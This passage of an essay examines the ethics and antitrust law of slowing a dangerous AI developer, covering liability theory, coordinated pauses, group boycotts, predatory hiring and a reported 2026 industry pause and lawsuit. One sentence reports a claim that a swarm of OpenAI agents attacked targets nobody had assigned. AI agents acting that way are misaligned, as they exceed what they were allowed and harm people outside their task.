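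If a developer is more like the child than the enemy, slowing it could still be the lesser evil, as quarantining the child might be. But the actor would need to expect a much larger benefit and ought to compensate the developer. For example, a cloud company that cut off a customer for this reason could pay for the customer to move to other machines.

### Who shares the liability

Slowing a company harms the people connected with it. Engineers may lose bonuses, shareholders may lose money, and users may lose a service. McMahan thinks that whether someone is liable to be harmed depends on what that person has done, not on group membership. People can be liable even if they never carry out the final act. An official who supplied dishonest legal arguments for torture can be liable to harm that prevents it, but a murderer's mother is not liable merely because she had a child.

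An engineer who knowingly trains a dangerous model is more like the official than the mother. She can usually find other work, so she has less excuse than a conscript. A safety researcher at the same company may not be liable at all if her work makes a disaster less likely. Saba Bazargan would also consider her intentions. In an example based on his work, a bank robbers' lookout falls asleep and contributes nothing, but he is still liable because he joined the robbery meaning to do his part. A safety researcher who wants the company to build the dangerous model might be liable for the same reason.

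Shareholders also differ in how much they contributed. An early investor may have made the project possible, while someone whose pension fund owns a few shares has done almost nothing. In *Duty and Liability* (2012), Victor Tadros finds McMahan's focus on responsibility for creating the threat too restrictive. Some philosophers think that people can also become liable by failing to prevent a harm they could easily have prevented. On that view, a large shareholder who could have voted to stop a reckless project, but didn't bother, may have little complaint about losing money when someone else stops it.

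Most users contribute very little to the danger and foresee even less of it. McMahan and Cécile Fabre think that most civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to be killed for it. Helen Frowe is less sure that a small contribution protects anyone from liability, and cases like the bath support her. The disagreement matters less for chatbot users, because having to change chatbots is a small loss for most of them. Some users would lose much more, such as a hospital that relies on the developer's model. The hospital has done nothing wrong, so cutting off the model would be justified only if the good it did were much greater than the harm to the hospital's patients.

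The harm must also be of a kind that prevents the threat. Being liable to lose her bonus when a project stops does not make an engineer liable to have strangers frighten her at home.

### Milder means and the right to decide

Defenders must use the least harmful means that is likely enough to work, and harm to liable people counts for less than harm to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which killing an attacker would save the victim 90% of the time. Killing seems necessary if breaking the attacker's arm would work only 10% of the time, but it may not be if breaking the arm would work 70% of the time. Similarly, a complaint to a regulator may be the right choice even if cutting off a developer's chips is more likely to slow it.

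Some philosophers also compare different ways of doing an equal amount of good. Suppose Alice and Vicky are each being attacked, and you have time to save only one of them. You would have to kill Alice's attacker, but you could scare off Vicky's with a loud noise. It seems wrong to save Alice. Likewise, if a funder could lower the risk equally by paying for safety research or by crippling a company, it should pay for the research.

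It also matters why no milder option is left. If a victim destroys his own stun gun and then shoots his attacker, he can't easily say that he had to shoot. Philosophers disagree about whether the shooting is wrong or only harder to justify. A company that lobbied against AI regulation would be in a similar position if it later obstructed a rival and argued that it had no regulator to turn to.

McMahan explains that the law forbids preventive self-defence partly because the police and the courts are supposed to make it unnecessary. In the Paralysis Case they fail because the enemy deceives them. A regulator can fail by being too slow, but that justifies acting in its place only if the danger will arrive before the regulator can act. Even then, a temporary measure that the regulator can undo is better than a permanent one. A regulator that has examined the evidence and decided that a developer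 may continue has rejected the actor's argument, which is different from being deceived or absent.

A private actor also has to ask whether the people it wants to protect would agree. Many philosophers think that we may not defend someone who validly refuses our help, but members of a group may disagree about whether they want it. If a father is beating his five adult children and only one of them wants help, a rescuer may still stop him, because protecting that one child is reason enough. But if the rescue would kill a bystander, and only saving all five could justify this, Jonathan Parry argues that the refusals count against it. People also disagree about how much risk from AI to accept. Someone with a fatal disease, for example, might accept more in return for a faster cure. An elected government can claim some authority to settle such disagreements, but a company or a campaign group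 cannot.

### Two drivers and a crowd

AI companies sometimes want to slow a rival while building the same technology themselves. Suppose Ana and Ben are racing their cars towards a square full of people, and either may fail to stop in time. Ana could call the police, let down Ben's tyres while he refuels, or block him with her car.

**A bystander acts.** Carla is not in the race. She calls the police, learns that they can't arrive in time, and lets down Ben's tyres. Ben has no legitimate complaint, because he is knowingly endangering the crowd and flat tyres do him little harm. Carla should do the same to Ana if she can.

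Suppose Ana and Ben are racing, and Ana lets down Ben's tyres and drives on. Ben is no less liable to be harmed because Ana is racing too, but she is also liable. In *Justification and Liability in War*, McMahan reports a similar objection from Steinhoff: soldiers with a just cause also endanger innocent people, so by McMahan's own criterion they seem to be liable as well.

Ana also had the milder option of slowing down. This would have removed her part of the danger at once, and Ben might have slowed down too if he had nobody to race. An innocent victim may break an attacker's leg to avoid a broken arm, because harm to the attacker counts for less. Ana is as responsible for the danger as Ben, so she can't discount harm to him in this way. She has to give losing the race herself the same weight as Ben losing it.

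Anyone who claims the right to slow a dangerous developer has to accept the same rule when others apply it to her. McMahan raises this problem about the invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration cited Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, its recent wars and its threats, but critics replied that the United States also had such weapons, had recently fought wars and had made threats. An AI company that says others may slow a rival for racing towards dangerous systems gives them the same reason to slow the company itself.

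**Ana stops and then blocks Ben.** She gives up the prize and parks across the road so that Ben can't get past. This is much easier to defend, because she no longer endangers the crowd and gains nothing from Ben's delay. Her earlier racing may make her a hypocrite, but it is no reason to let Ben reach the square.

**Ana has better brakes.** Suppose her chance of hitting someone is 1% and Ben's is 10%. McMahan argues that if several people are responsible for a threat and can't share the burden of preventing it, the most responsible person should bear it all, even if the others are only slightly less responsible. So if Carla can stop only one car, and Ben knows how bad his brakes are, she should stop his. This is the best argument for a company that says it is safer than its rival. However, it shows only that Ben should be the first to stop. It doesn't justify Ana in continuing to expose the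 crowd to a 1% risk to win a prize.

Ben may also think his brakes are better, and he and Ana can't both be right. Someone with no car in the race should test both cars' brakes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing is morally justified only if your own victory would be much better for the world than a rival's, so having slightly better brakes would not be enough.

**A lorry without brakes is close behind.** If Ana pulls over, the lorry will reach the square. If she stays in front and drives slowly, she can hold up both Ben and the lorry. She then has a good reason to stay on the road, as long as she does slow down. A leading AI company would like to be in this position, but it does not physically block other companies, and its products and papers may even show them how to advance.

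### Whether a careful developer may take part

People who would censure every frontier developer can start from a rule that most of us accept. If several gangs are planning to murder Bob, you may not join them just because your method is a little less likely to kill him. A company that believes its work has a substantial chance of killing everyone is doing something worse, and its rivals' recklessness does not excuse it. It also can't defend itself by calling the technology inevitable, since it is helping to make it so. Such rules are most useful when the stakes are enormous, because that is when ambitious people most easily persuade themselves that they are an exception. And if a leading company closed because it thought its own work too dangerous, that might convince others that the danger was real.

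On this view, good intentions do not protect a careful developer from liability. McMahan doubts that they protect even an ambulance driver responding to an accident. If the ambulance goes out of control, there seems to be no principled way to exempt its driver while holding an ordinary motorist liable.

The opposing argument is that the comparison with Bob ignores the most important fact, which is what happens if the careful developer leaves. The danger may then be greater, because a careless rival takes the lead. If the careful developer stays, it can study dangerous systems, show that safety measures are affordable, and argue for regulation with an authority that outsiders lack. If this makes a catastrophe less likely than it would be otherwise, the company's work may be the lesser evil. It may even be easier to defend than turning the trolley, which sacrifices a workman who was otherwise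 safe, because a developer that lowers everyone's risk sacrifices nobody. McMahan holds that people who act with a real lesser-evil justification are not liable to defensive harm, so slowing this developer would wrong it.

Those at risk might still claim a right to resist. McMahan discusses a pilot who is justified in bombing a military target even though the explosion will kill innocent civilians nearby. In 2005 he thought the civilians may shoot the pilot down, while outsiders must stay neutral. By 2014, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he was arguing that people may not kill someone who is justified in endangering them, though they may save themselves by harmless means, such as jamming the switch that would turn a trolley towards them. Frowe rules out even harmless resistance, arguing that an act can't be both morally required and permissible to prevent. The dispute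 hardly matters for a careful developer, because if the company makes people safer, stopping it would only endanger them.

The case for taking part therefore depends on whether the company's presence actually lowers the risk, after counting how much it speeds up its rivals. Sincere motives are not enough, just as McMahan thinks soldiers who enlisted for admirable reasons can still be liable if their government is about to send them into an unjust war. Because the company has a financial interest in the answer, outsiders should judge whether it is still helping.

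If a company builds dangerous systems only because its rivals would otherwise lead, its justification also depends on those rivals continuing. It therefore has no good reason to oppose a law that would effectively stop every developer.

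## Acting alone and acting together under antitrust law

Companies that would stop if their rivals did don't have to wait for a law requiring it. They could agree to slow down together, or to cut off a developer that refused. In the United States, either agreement may break antitrust law, which protects competition, although each company could usually slow down or cut off the developer on its own.

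### One company or several

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies only if at least two separate businesses have agreed on something. Section 2 also covers a company acting alone, but only if it has a monopoly or is close to getting one.

To show that a company has monopolised a market, a plaintiff must prove that it has monopoly power, roughly the power to control prices or shut out competitors, and that it gained or kept that power by improper means rather than by offering something better. An attempt to monopolise requires anticompetitive conduct, an intention to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success. Courts have no exact market-share cut-off for monopoly power. In a 1945 case about the aluminium company Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand thought that 90% of a market was enough, 60 or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was certainly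 too little.

A developer with 5% of the market could therefore refuse to let a rival use its models, or stop buying from any cloud company that served the rival, with little risk of liability under section 2. If it and another small developer agreed to do this, section 1 would apply. A company that dominates the supply of something developers need has less freedom, even when it acts alone.

The Supreme Court explained in *Copperweld* (1984) why antitrust law treats companies acting together differently from a company acting alone. A company has to make decisions alone to compete, and judges who examined every aggressive decision might discourage competition. When competitors agree, one decision replaces several, and customers can no longer turn from one company to another. This partly answers the Lord Chancellor in *Crofter*, who found it hard to say why the number of people acting should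 matter.

The rule makes it legally risky to deliberate together, one of the remedies for the unilateralist's curse, because most of those a worried developer would consult are its competitors. If they all stop dealing with the suspect company soon afterwards, a plaintiff will cite the conversation as evidence of an agreement. The developer would be safer taking its evidence about the company to a regulator or an independent evaluator and then making its own decision.

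### Two ways of judging an agreement

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them because of their type. The main examples are agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. Companies cannot defend such an agreement by showing that it was reasonable or did no harm.

Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, by their effects on competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, usually by proving that the companies have power over a market. The companies can then show that the agreement also benefits competition, for example by leading to a better product. The plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

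The method a court chooses often decides the case. The legal scholar Michael Carrier found in 2009 that plaintiffs had failed at the first step in 97% of rule-of-reason cases decided over the previous ten years.

A *group boycott* is an agreement among firms not to deal with a particular firm, or to get others not to. Courts may condemn a boycott per se or judge it under the rule of reason. They are most likely to condemn it per se if competitors with market power pressure suppliers or customers to stop dealing with a rival. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court said that judges should not automatically condemn a buying cooperative for expelling a member unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. Two tiny AI companies that jointly refused to deal with a third would probably face the rule of reason, and would probably win.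 If the same two companies agreed to limit their own output, their small size would not be a defense.

If an illegal agreement harms someone's business or property, that person or company can sue for three times the loss, and a court can make any one of the companies in the agreement pay the whole amount. Suppose ten million people pay $20 a month for chatbots, and an agreement makes those subscriptions worth 5% less for a year. The loss is $120 million, and any one of the companies might have to pay $360 million.

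### Whether a good cause is a defence

In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), the Supreme Court considered a boycott by dress and fabric makers who wanted to stop other manufacturers from copying their designs, which they saw as theft. The Guild's members refused to sell to shops that stocked the copies, and some 12,000 shops agreed to cooperate. The Guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, held trials and appeals over whether a dress was a copy, and fined members who sold to a blacklisted shop.

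The Court ruled against the Guild, saying that even if copying had been illegal, businesses would have had no right to join together to punish it by restraining trade. It compared the Guild to a private government. AI companies would be in much the same position if they set up a panel to decide which developer was too reckless to supply, however fair its hearings were.

Unlike the Guild, which was protecting its members' sales, the defendant in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) said it was protecting lives. The society forbade its members to discuss fees with a customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and produce unsafe buildings. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (Nicholas Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026).

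The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so defendants cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, even if the danger is real and their concern is sincere. They may still argue that the agreement makes competition work better. AI companies could probably defend a shared safety test on the ground that it helps customers compare models. They would have more trouble defending an agreement to release fewer models if their reason is that racing is dangerous, since that is close to what the engineers argued.

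Dentists in Indiana made a similar argument about health. They had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, who wanted to check whether treatments were necessary. The dentists said insurers would misread the X-rays and deny patients needed care. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1986, although it applied the rule of reason and so examined the justification.

Felstead thinks the argument that frontier AI is different may have some merit, because the possible harms are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a badly built bridge also endangers people who didn't hire the engineer, and the Court still rejected the society's defence.

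### The doctors and the chiropractors

Courts have come closest to accepting a safety defence for a boycott in *Wilk v. American Medical Association*. From the 1960s, the association's ethical rules barred doctors from associating professionally with chiropractors, who treat patients mainly by manipulating the spine. Doctors could not refer patients to a chiropractor, accept referrals from one, or teach at a chiropractic school. In 1966 the association called chiropractic an unscientific cult. Its Committee on Quackery aimed to contain and eventually eliminate chiropractic.

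Chester Wilk and four other chiropractors sued in 1976. A jury found for the defendants, but in 1983 a federal appeals court in Chicago ordered a new trial. It declined to treat the boycott as illegal per se, because the association might have been acting for patients rather than for its members' income. If the chiropractors proved harm to competition, the association could still escape liability through what became known as the patient-care defence. It had to prove four things:

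1. It was genuinely concerned about scientific method in the care of patients.
2. This concern was objectively reasonable.
3. The concern was the main motive for the boycott.
4. The association could not have met the concern adequately in a way that restricted competition less.

At the second trial, in 1987, Judge Susan Getzendanner accepted the first and third points, finding that the doctors really were worried about patients and that this was their main reason for acting. She rejected the other two. Witnesses for both sides had testified that some chiropractic treatments worked, and the association had recognised that chiropractic began to improve in the early 1970s. The boycott lasted until 1980, so the association could not show that its concern had been reasonable throughout. It also could not show that a milder approach, such as a public information campaign, would have failed.

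The appeals court upheld this decision in 1990. Individual doctors could still refuse to work with chiropractors if they thought it best for their patients, but the association could not organise a refusal for the whole profession.

### If developers shunned a reckless one

Suppose three leading developers learn that a fourth releases its models without testing whether they help people make biological weapons. The three agree to deny it their safety research and to stop buying from any cloud company that serves it. The cloud boycott is especially risky because it uses the group's buying power to cut a competitor off from its suppliers. A court might hold the boycott illegal per se, without considering the group's safety reasons.

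If a court did apply the four parts of the *Wilk* defence, the three companies would have to meet each of them:

- **Genuine concern.** They would need records from before the boycott that show real alarm about the missing tests. It would help if each company had run the same tests on its own models and published the results.
- **Reasonable concern.** An independent evaluator's finding would count for much more than the companies' own opinion. The finding would also have to stay current. AI models change within months, so a boycott based on one model could lose its justification when the next one came out. A boycott that ended automatically unless an outsider renewed it would avoid the American Medical Association's mistake.
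- **Main motive.** Doctors competed with chiropractors for some patients, but AI developers compete with each other for almost everything. An email that welcomed the fourth company's lost sales would do great damage in court.
- **No milder means.** The companies could have published the evidence, warned customers, or asked a regulator to act. They would have to show that such steps had failed or would have come too late.

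The fourth requirement is probably the hardest for them to meet. Publishing a test result lets each customer and supplier decide separately, and may slow the reckless company almost as much as a boycott would.

In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer sued a gas industry association that had refused its burner a seal of approval. Gas companies in the association would not supply gas for burners without the seal. The manufacturer said that the tests were not objective and that its competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed. Lacking a seal would otherwise have meant only bad publicity, but the joint refusal to supply gas excluded the burner from the market because customers could not use it without gas.

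AI companies should not rely heavily on *Wilk*. Only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin have to follow the appeals court that devised the defence, and most large AI companies are in California. The defence was also designed for doctors, who owe each patient a personal duty. A developer's claim to be protecting humanity is closer to the public safety argument that the Society of Professional Engineers made and the Supreme Court rejected.

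Still, companies can use *Wilk* to test their own plans. The association was sincere and had good reasons, at least at the start, but it kept its boycott going too long and gave too little thought to milder alternatives.

### The slowdown calls of 2026

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, withdrew their guidance on collaborations among competitors. Early in 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, and the law firm Pillsbury reported that they had extended the comment deadline to 21 May. According to Felstead, several commenters asked the agencies to protect AI companies' cooperation on safety.

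In June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead replied in an article on 29 June that antitrust law might forbid the arrangement. Rivals who promised each other to halt work on new models would arguably be limiting their output, and a court that saw the pause that way would condemn it per se.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that AI was beginning to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had recently attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. It proposed three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.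 Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination in the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) summarises the public replies to the essay as they appear in the lawsuit that followed. Within about an hour, Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and committed OpenAI to the first step. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company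 had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September in a federal court in northern California. Their only claim in *Buist v. Anthropic*, brought under section 1, is that the companies agreed to improve their models more slowly, so subscribers get less for the same price than they would have under competition. They want triple damages, an order ending the agreement, and permission to represent other subscribers.

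The plaintiffs do not say that the companies invented the danger, and after *Professional Engineers* they have little need to dispute the companies' sincerity. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among powerful companies controlled its safety, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs also do not object to the companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

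The plaintiffs' harder task is to prove an agreement. Levine notes that plaintiffs in a price-fixing case normally describe a private arrangement, but these plaintiffs say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed theirs in public. An agreement can legally be made that way. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all their names on it, proposing restrictions on cheap cinemas. The distributors largely went along, and the Supreme Court allowed the inference that they had conspired. But each distributor had changed its terms of business, whereas someone who writes that Dario is right may only be expressing an opinion.

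Altman's remark about not waiting is also less damning in context. In a reply about consistent safety requirements, he was referring to beginning "the work of providing this confidence". The first step, which OpenAI accepted, gives evaluators access and does not limit output. The private meetings may matter more, especially if the companies discussed release dates or training plans.

The plaintiffs will also have difficulty proving a loss. They admit the alleged agreement is too recent to have affected any product that subscribers have used, but they say it has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release new models.

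As of 3 October, none of the four companies had responded in court. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is on 23 December 2026. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms of his 29 September White House meeting with AI leaders as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Encouragement to self-police does not protect companies that agree to slow down from antitrust liability. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices said that federal officials knew about their schemes. The Supreme Court answered that even if officials had "winked at them or tacitly approved them", the companies would have no immunity.

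In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI may improve itself without people, and govern the pace of frontier development. Anthropic also took first steps towards these rules on its own. Neither approach needs an agreement with a competitor. Antitrust law generally protects sincere lobbying of government, and section 1 does not apply to a company that restrains only itself without agreeing with anyone.

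### How the legal risk grows with commitment

A pause that depends on each company's goodwill is lawful but could easily break down. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more reliable scheme called coordinated pausing. Under this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it and the others are told, so that they can pause work on similar models. Researchers then study the capability and look for ways to control it. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety standards.

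Alaga and Schuett described several ways to organise this, and Felstead shows that the legal risk varies with how firmly the developers commit themselves.

| Version | What holds developers to the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Public pressure; each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each company's separate contract with an auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
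| Pausing agreement | The companies' promises to each other | High, because a court may see a plain limit on output |
| Legal requirement | A law that applies to every frontier developer | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that would make a pause work also make it easier to prosecute. Companies will not stop unless they can check that their rivals have stopped too, and they need some penalty for cheating. But notices, inspections and penalties are strong evidence of an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness helps firms restrain themselves. Antitrust courts have long worried about such openness because cartel members also need to monitor each other.

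A shared auditor does not remove the problem, because courts can find a single conspiracy among companies that each deal only with the same intermediary. The scheme would be easier to defend if the auditor told each developer only about its own model and each decided separately what to do. But then other developers would not learn that they were about to build something dangerous, and spreading that warning is one of the scheme's main purposes.

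### Pausing together and shutting a company out

Companies in a mutual pause restrict themselves, whereas companies engaged in joint exclusion restrict someone who has not agreed. Both can be illegal per se in the United States, but they harm different people and differ as evidence of good faith.

Customers are the likely victims of a pause, since they wait longer for better models. A company outside the agreement usually gains because its rivals have slowed down, so Meta could hardly claim that it had lost money if Anthropic and OpenAI paused. *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) notes that Zuckerberg wants no part in a joint slowdown. But if the companies that paused tried to cut Meta off from cloud computing for refusing to join, Meta would be the obvious victim and could sue for triple damages.

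A mutual pause is also better evidence than an exclusion that the companies are worried about safety, since each gives up progress it could have sold. The organisers of an exclusion give up much less and may gain the target's customers. But companies may also have commercial reasons to pause. A leader that fears its rivals will soon overtake it may be glad to freeze everyone's position, and companies short of money may welcome an excuse to spend less on training. One sign of a sincere pause is that the leader gives up at least as much as the followers.

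An agreement to pause can easily grow to include a boycott. A pause that leaves out one strong developer gains little time, so its members will be tempted to make that developer join. They can argue with it in public or ask Congress to require everyone to pause. If they agree to withhold something the developer needs, their agreement becomes a boycott as well as a limit on output.

European law distinguishes pausing from excluding more clearly than US law does. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements, and Article 102 covers abuse by dominant companies. As in the United States, a small company acting alone therefore has more freedom than two acting together. But Article 102 usually applies at lower market shares than section 2 of the Sherman Act, and it doesn't cover a company's attempt to become dominant.

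The larger difference is in Article 101, which allows a restrictive agreement under four conditions. The agreement must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission used this exception to let manufacturers of more than 90% of Europe's washing machines agree to stop making the least energy-efficient ones. The Commission counted lower electricity bills and less pollution as benefits. AI companies could try to use the same defense for a narrow agreement not to release models that fail a safety test. A general slowdown would be much harder to defend as technical progress.

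In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice was less sympathetic to a boycott of a company accused of breaking the law. Three Slovak banks had agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a competing currency dealer, and said it was operating without the required licence. The court held that this did not excuse the agreement, because enforcing the law is the job of public authorities, not private companies. Developers who jointly cut off a rival for breaking safety rules would not be excused either.

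### Whether AI companies should have an exemption

The first argument for an exemption is that companies are unsure what antitrust law allows. The law firm Cadwalader's *In a Once-In-A-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment* (2026) notes the agencies' concern that a lack of guidance may be deterring collaborations that would help competition. For AI companies, useful cooperation may be as simple as warning each other about a new way around their safeguards. Felstead argues that the fear of litigation deters companies from cooperating even if they would eventually win. They could face years of proceedings, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

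Others think this fear is exaggerated. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, through existing channels. For example, a company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned collaboration, although the answer does not bind states or private plaintiffs. Under a 1984 law, courts judge joint research projects by the rule of reason, and companies that register a project risk single rather than triple damages. The law would help developers study dangerous behaviour together, but it generally does not protect an agreement to limit their other research.

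The main objection to an exemption is that companies might use it to hide ordinary collusion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the AI race when he asked everyone to slow down, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Both criticisms could be right even if Amodei is sincere, because others who used the exemption might not be.

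In the 1950s the big American carmakers agreed to work together on devices to reduce exhaust pollution and to share the patents. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them, alleging that they had used the arrangement to delay the devices and avoid competing over them. The carmakers settled without admitting this. AI companies with an antitrust exemption might similarly agree to delay costly safety work, or raise prices while nobody was releasing anything new.

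The danger of an exemption depends on what it covers. Jordan Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill in July 2026 to let AI companies share information about threats. That exemption would not cover slowing development. An exemption for pauses would need tighter limits: officials present at the meetings, an outside check on the danger, a fixed end date, and no discussion of prices or customers. Felstead supports a narrow mechanism of this general kind but opposes a full antitrust exemption for AI companies.

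Neither version needs to permit a joint boycott. If a developer is so reckless that others should stop dealing with it, a regulator can examine the evidence and order them to stop, and the developer can challenge the order in court. Until a regulator has that power, a supplier or competitor convinced of the danger can still refuse to deal with the developer, as long as it decides alone and has no monopoly to protect.

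## Hiring away a rival's staff

A company acting alone can also slow a rival by hiring its staff. Suppose Dana runs model training at a developer that many people fear. A competitor might hire her because it has work for her, or it might give her little to do and hire her mainly to keep her from her current employer. A campaigner might also persuade her to stop building AI altogether.

Her employer loses her in all three cases, but the effect on frontier development differs. If the competitor puts her to work, it gains her skill and her knowledge of what her old team tried, so it may speed up as much as her employer slows down. If it keeps her idle, no developer speeds up, at least until she resigns. If she leaves the field, no developer speeds up and nobody has to pay her to stay idle. A research institute that hires her to study the dangers of AI takes her out of frontier development and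 still uses her skills.

### What the worker's choice settles

All of this is easier to defend than cutting off a developer's chip supply, because it requires Dana's agreement. Her employer has no right to her work beyond what she has promised, and a rule that kept her there would put the burden of protecting the employer on her. She usually gains better pay or work she thinks is right, and she can go back if she regrets the move.

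An employee's consent to being hired away has to be informed. A company that promises her research work and then gives her nothing to do has deceived her, and her skills may be out of date by the time she finds out. A campaigner who frightens her into resigning has not persuaded her. Her consent also doesn't excuse a breach of contract or the theft of confidential files.

The usual objection to hiring someone only to deny her to a rival is that it wastes her talent. On Heath's view, companies are permitted to harm each other because outsiders benefit from the competition, but nobody benefits from an idle engineer. If she would otherwise be building something that endangers the public, though, the public loses less if she is idle and may even gain. This assumes that the hiring company is right about the danger.

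### When hiring is predatory

American courts have considered this kind of hiring under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the rule on monopolies. The leading case is *Universal Analytics, Inc. v. MacNeal-Schwendler Corporation* (1990), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judges believed it was the first reported case of its kind.

The two companies sold versions of NASTRAN, an engineering program originally developed by NASA. MacNeal-Schwendler had about 90% of the market and Universal Analytics (UAI) about 5%. In 1986 and 1987 MacNeal-Schwendler hired five of UAI's six key technical employees. Training a replacement took two years. Before the third hire, a senior manager recommended the candidate to the chief executive in a memo headed with an instruction to throw it out. The manager added, "we wound UAI again".

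The court held that hiring is predatory when a company acquires talent to deny it to a competitor rather than to use it. A plaintiff can prove this by showing that the company meant to harm the competitor without helping itself, or that it clearly did not use the people it hired. In a footnote, the judges suggested that a plaintiff could also show that the company expected to pay the new employees more than their work would bring in.

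Universal Analytics lost without a trial. The memo showed that hurting the competitor was one reason for the hire, but the main reason was to get a good programmer. All five had approached MacNeal-Schwendler themselves, largely through employment agencies, and all but one had been unhappy in their old jobs. Their pay rose by no more than 20%. They immediately started work in their own specialities, and no contract stopped them from going back.

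A company may therefore welcome the harm to a rival, as long as it really wants the employee. The rule is generous and probably sensible, since almost every employer that hires from a competitor knows the competitor will suffer. But it makes a sincere safety motive awkward to use as a defense, because a dominant developer that admitted hiring Dana only to stop her work would be supplying the evidence that Universal Analytics lacked.

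A plan to get round employees' contracts can be unlawful even if the new employer does put the employees to work. In *Taylor Publishing Company v. Jostens Inc*, Judge Garza (2000) considered a dispute between two makers of school yearbooks. Jostens, which had 40 to 50% of the market, hired several of Taylor's sales representatives. A Jostens executive had written that it would be best "to take Taylor out of business over the next several years". A jury awarded Taylor more than $25 million, but the trial judge overturned the verdict.

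The appeals court agreed that hiring the representatives was not predatory in itself, because Jostens wanted them for the sales they would bring. Garza contrasted this with a textbook example in which a dominant software company hires its rivals' best programmers and employs them as caretakers on programmers' salaries. But some of the representatives had promised not to compete with Taylor, and Jostens had planned to win over their customers anyway. The court held that this was exclusionary, since it could have harmed competition if it had fully succeeded. Taylor still lost, because it had also delivered yearbooks late in 1994 and never showed that any particular customer had left because of the hiring.

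Pittsburgh's second-largest hospital group, West Penn, had a stronger claim. In *West Penn Allegheny Health System, Inc. v. UPMC*, Judge Smith (2010) allowed it to proceed with a suit against the largest, UPMC, which had 55% of the local market for hospital services. West Penn alleged that UPMC had set out to hire an entire anaesthesiology staff, although UPMC's own analysis showed that doing so would lose money. The anaesthesiologists soon left because UPMC did not have enough operating rooms for them. UPMC also allegedly paid another doctor about $500,000, more than four times the doctor's previous salary and well above what the practice earned.

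Some of the doctors stayed at West Penn, but only after it raised their pay. UPMC seems to have understood that a failed offer could also do damage, since one executive wrote of a surgeon that, even if he stayed, UPMC would have forced his hospital to spend more. The court had to assume all this was true because the evidence had not yet been tested. If it was, UPMC had hired at least some of the doctors to hurt West Penn.

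These cases offer little protection to an AI developer today. Four or more companies are near the frontier, so a plaintiff would struggle to show that any of them has a monopoly or will soon get one. This would be even harder to show against a start-up that hires engineers from a much larger company. Evidence of a predatory motive may also be scarce, even where the motive exists. The law firm Foley & Lardner advises employers to record how they will use a new recruit and to write nothing that suggests a predatory reason for the hire.

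### The engineers who left xAI

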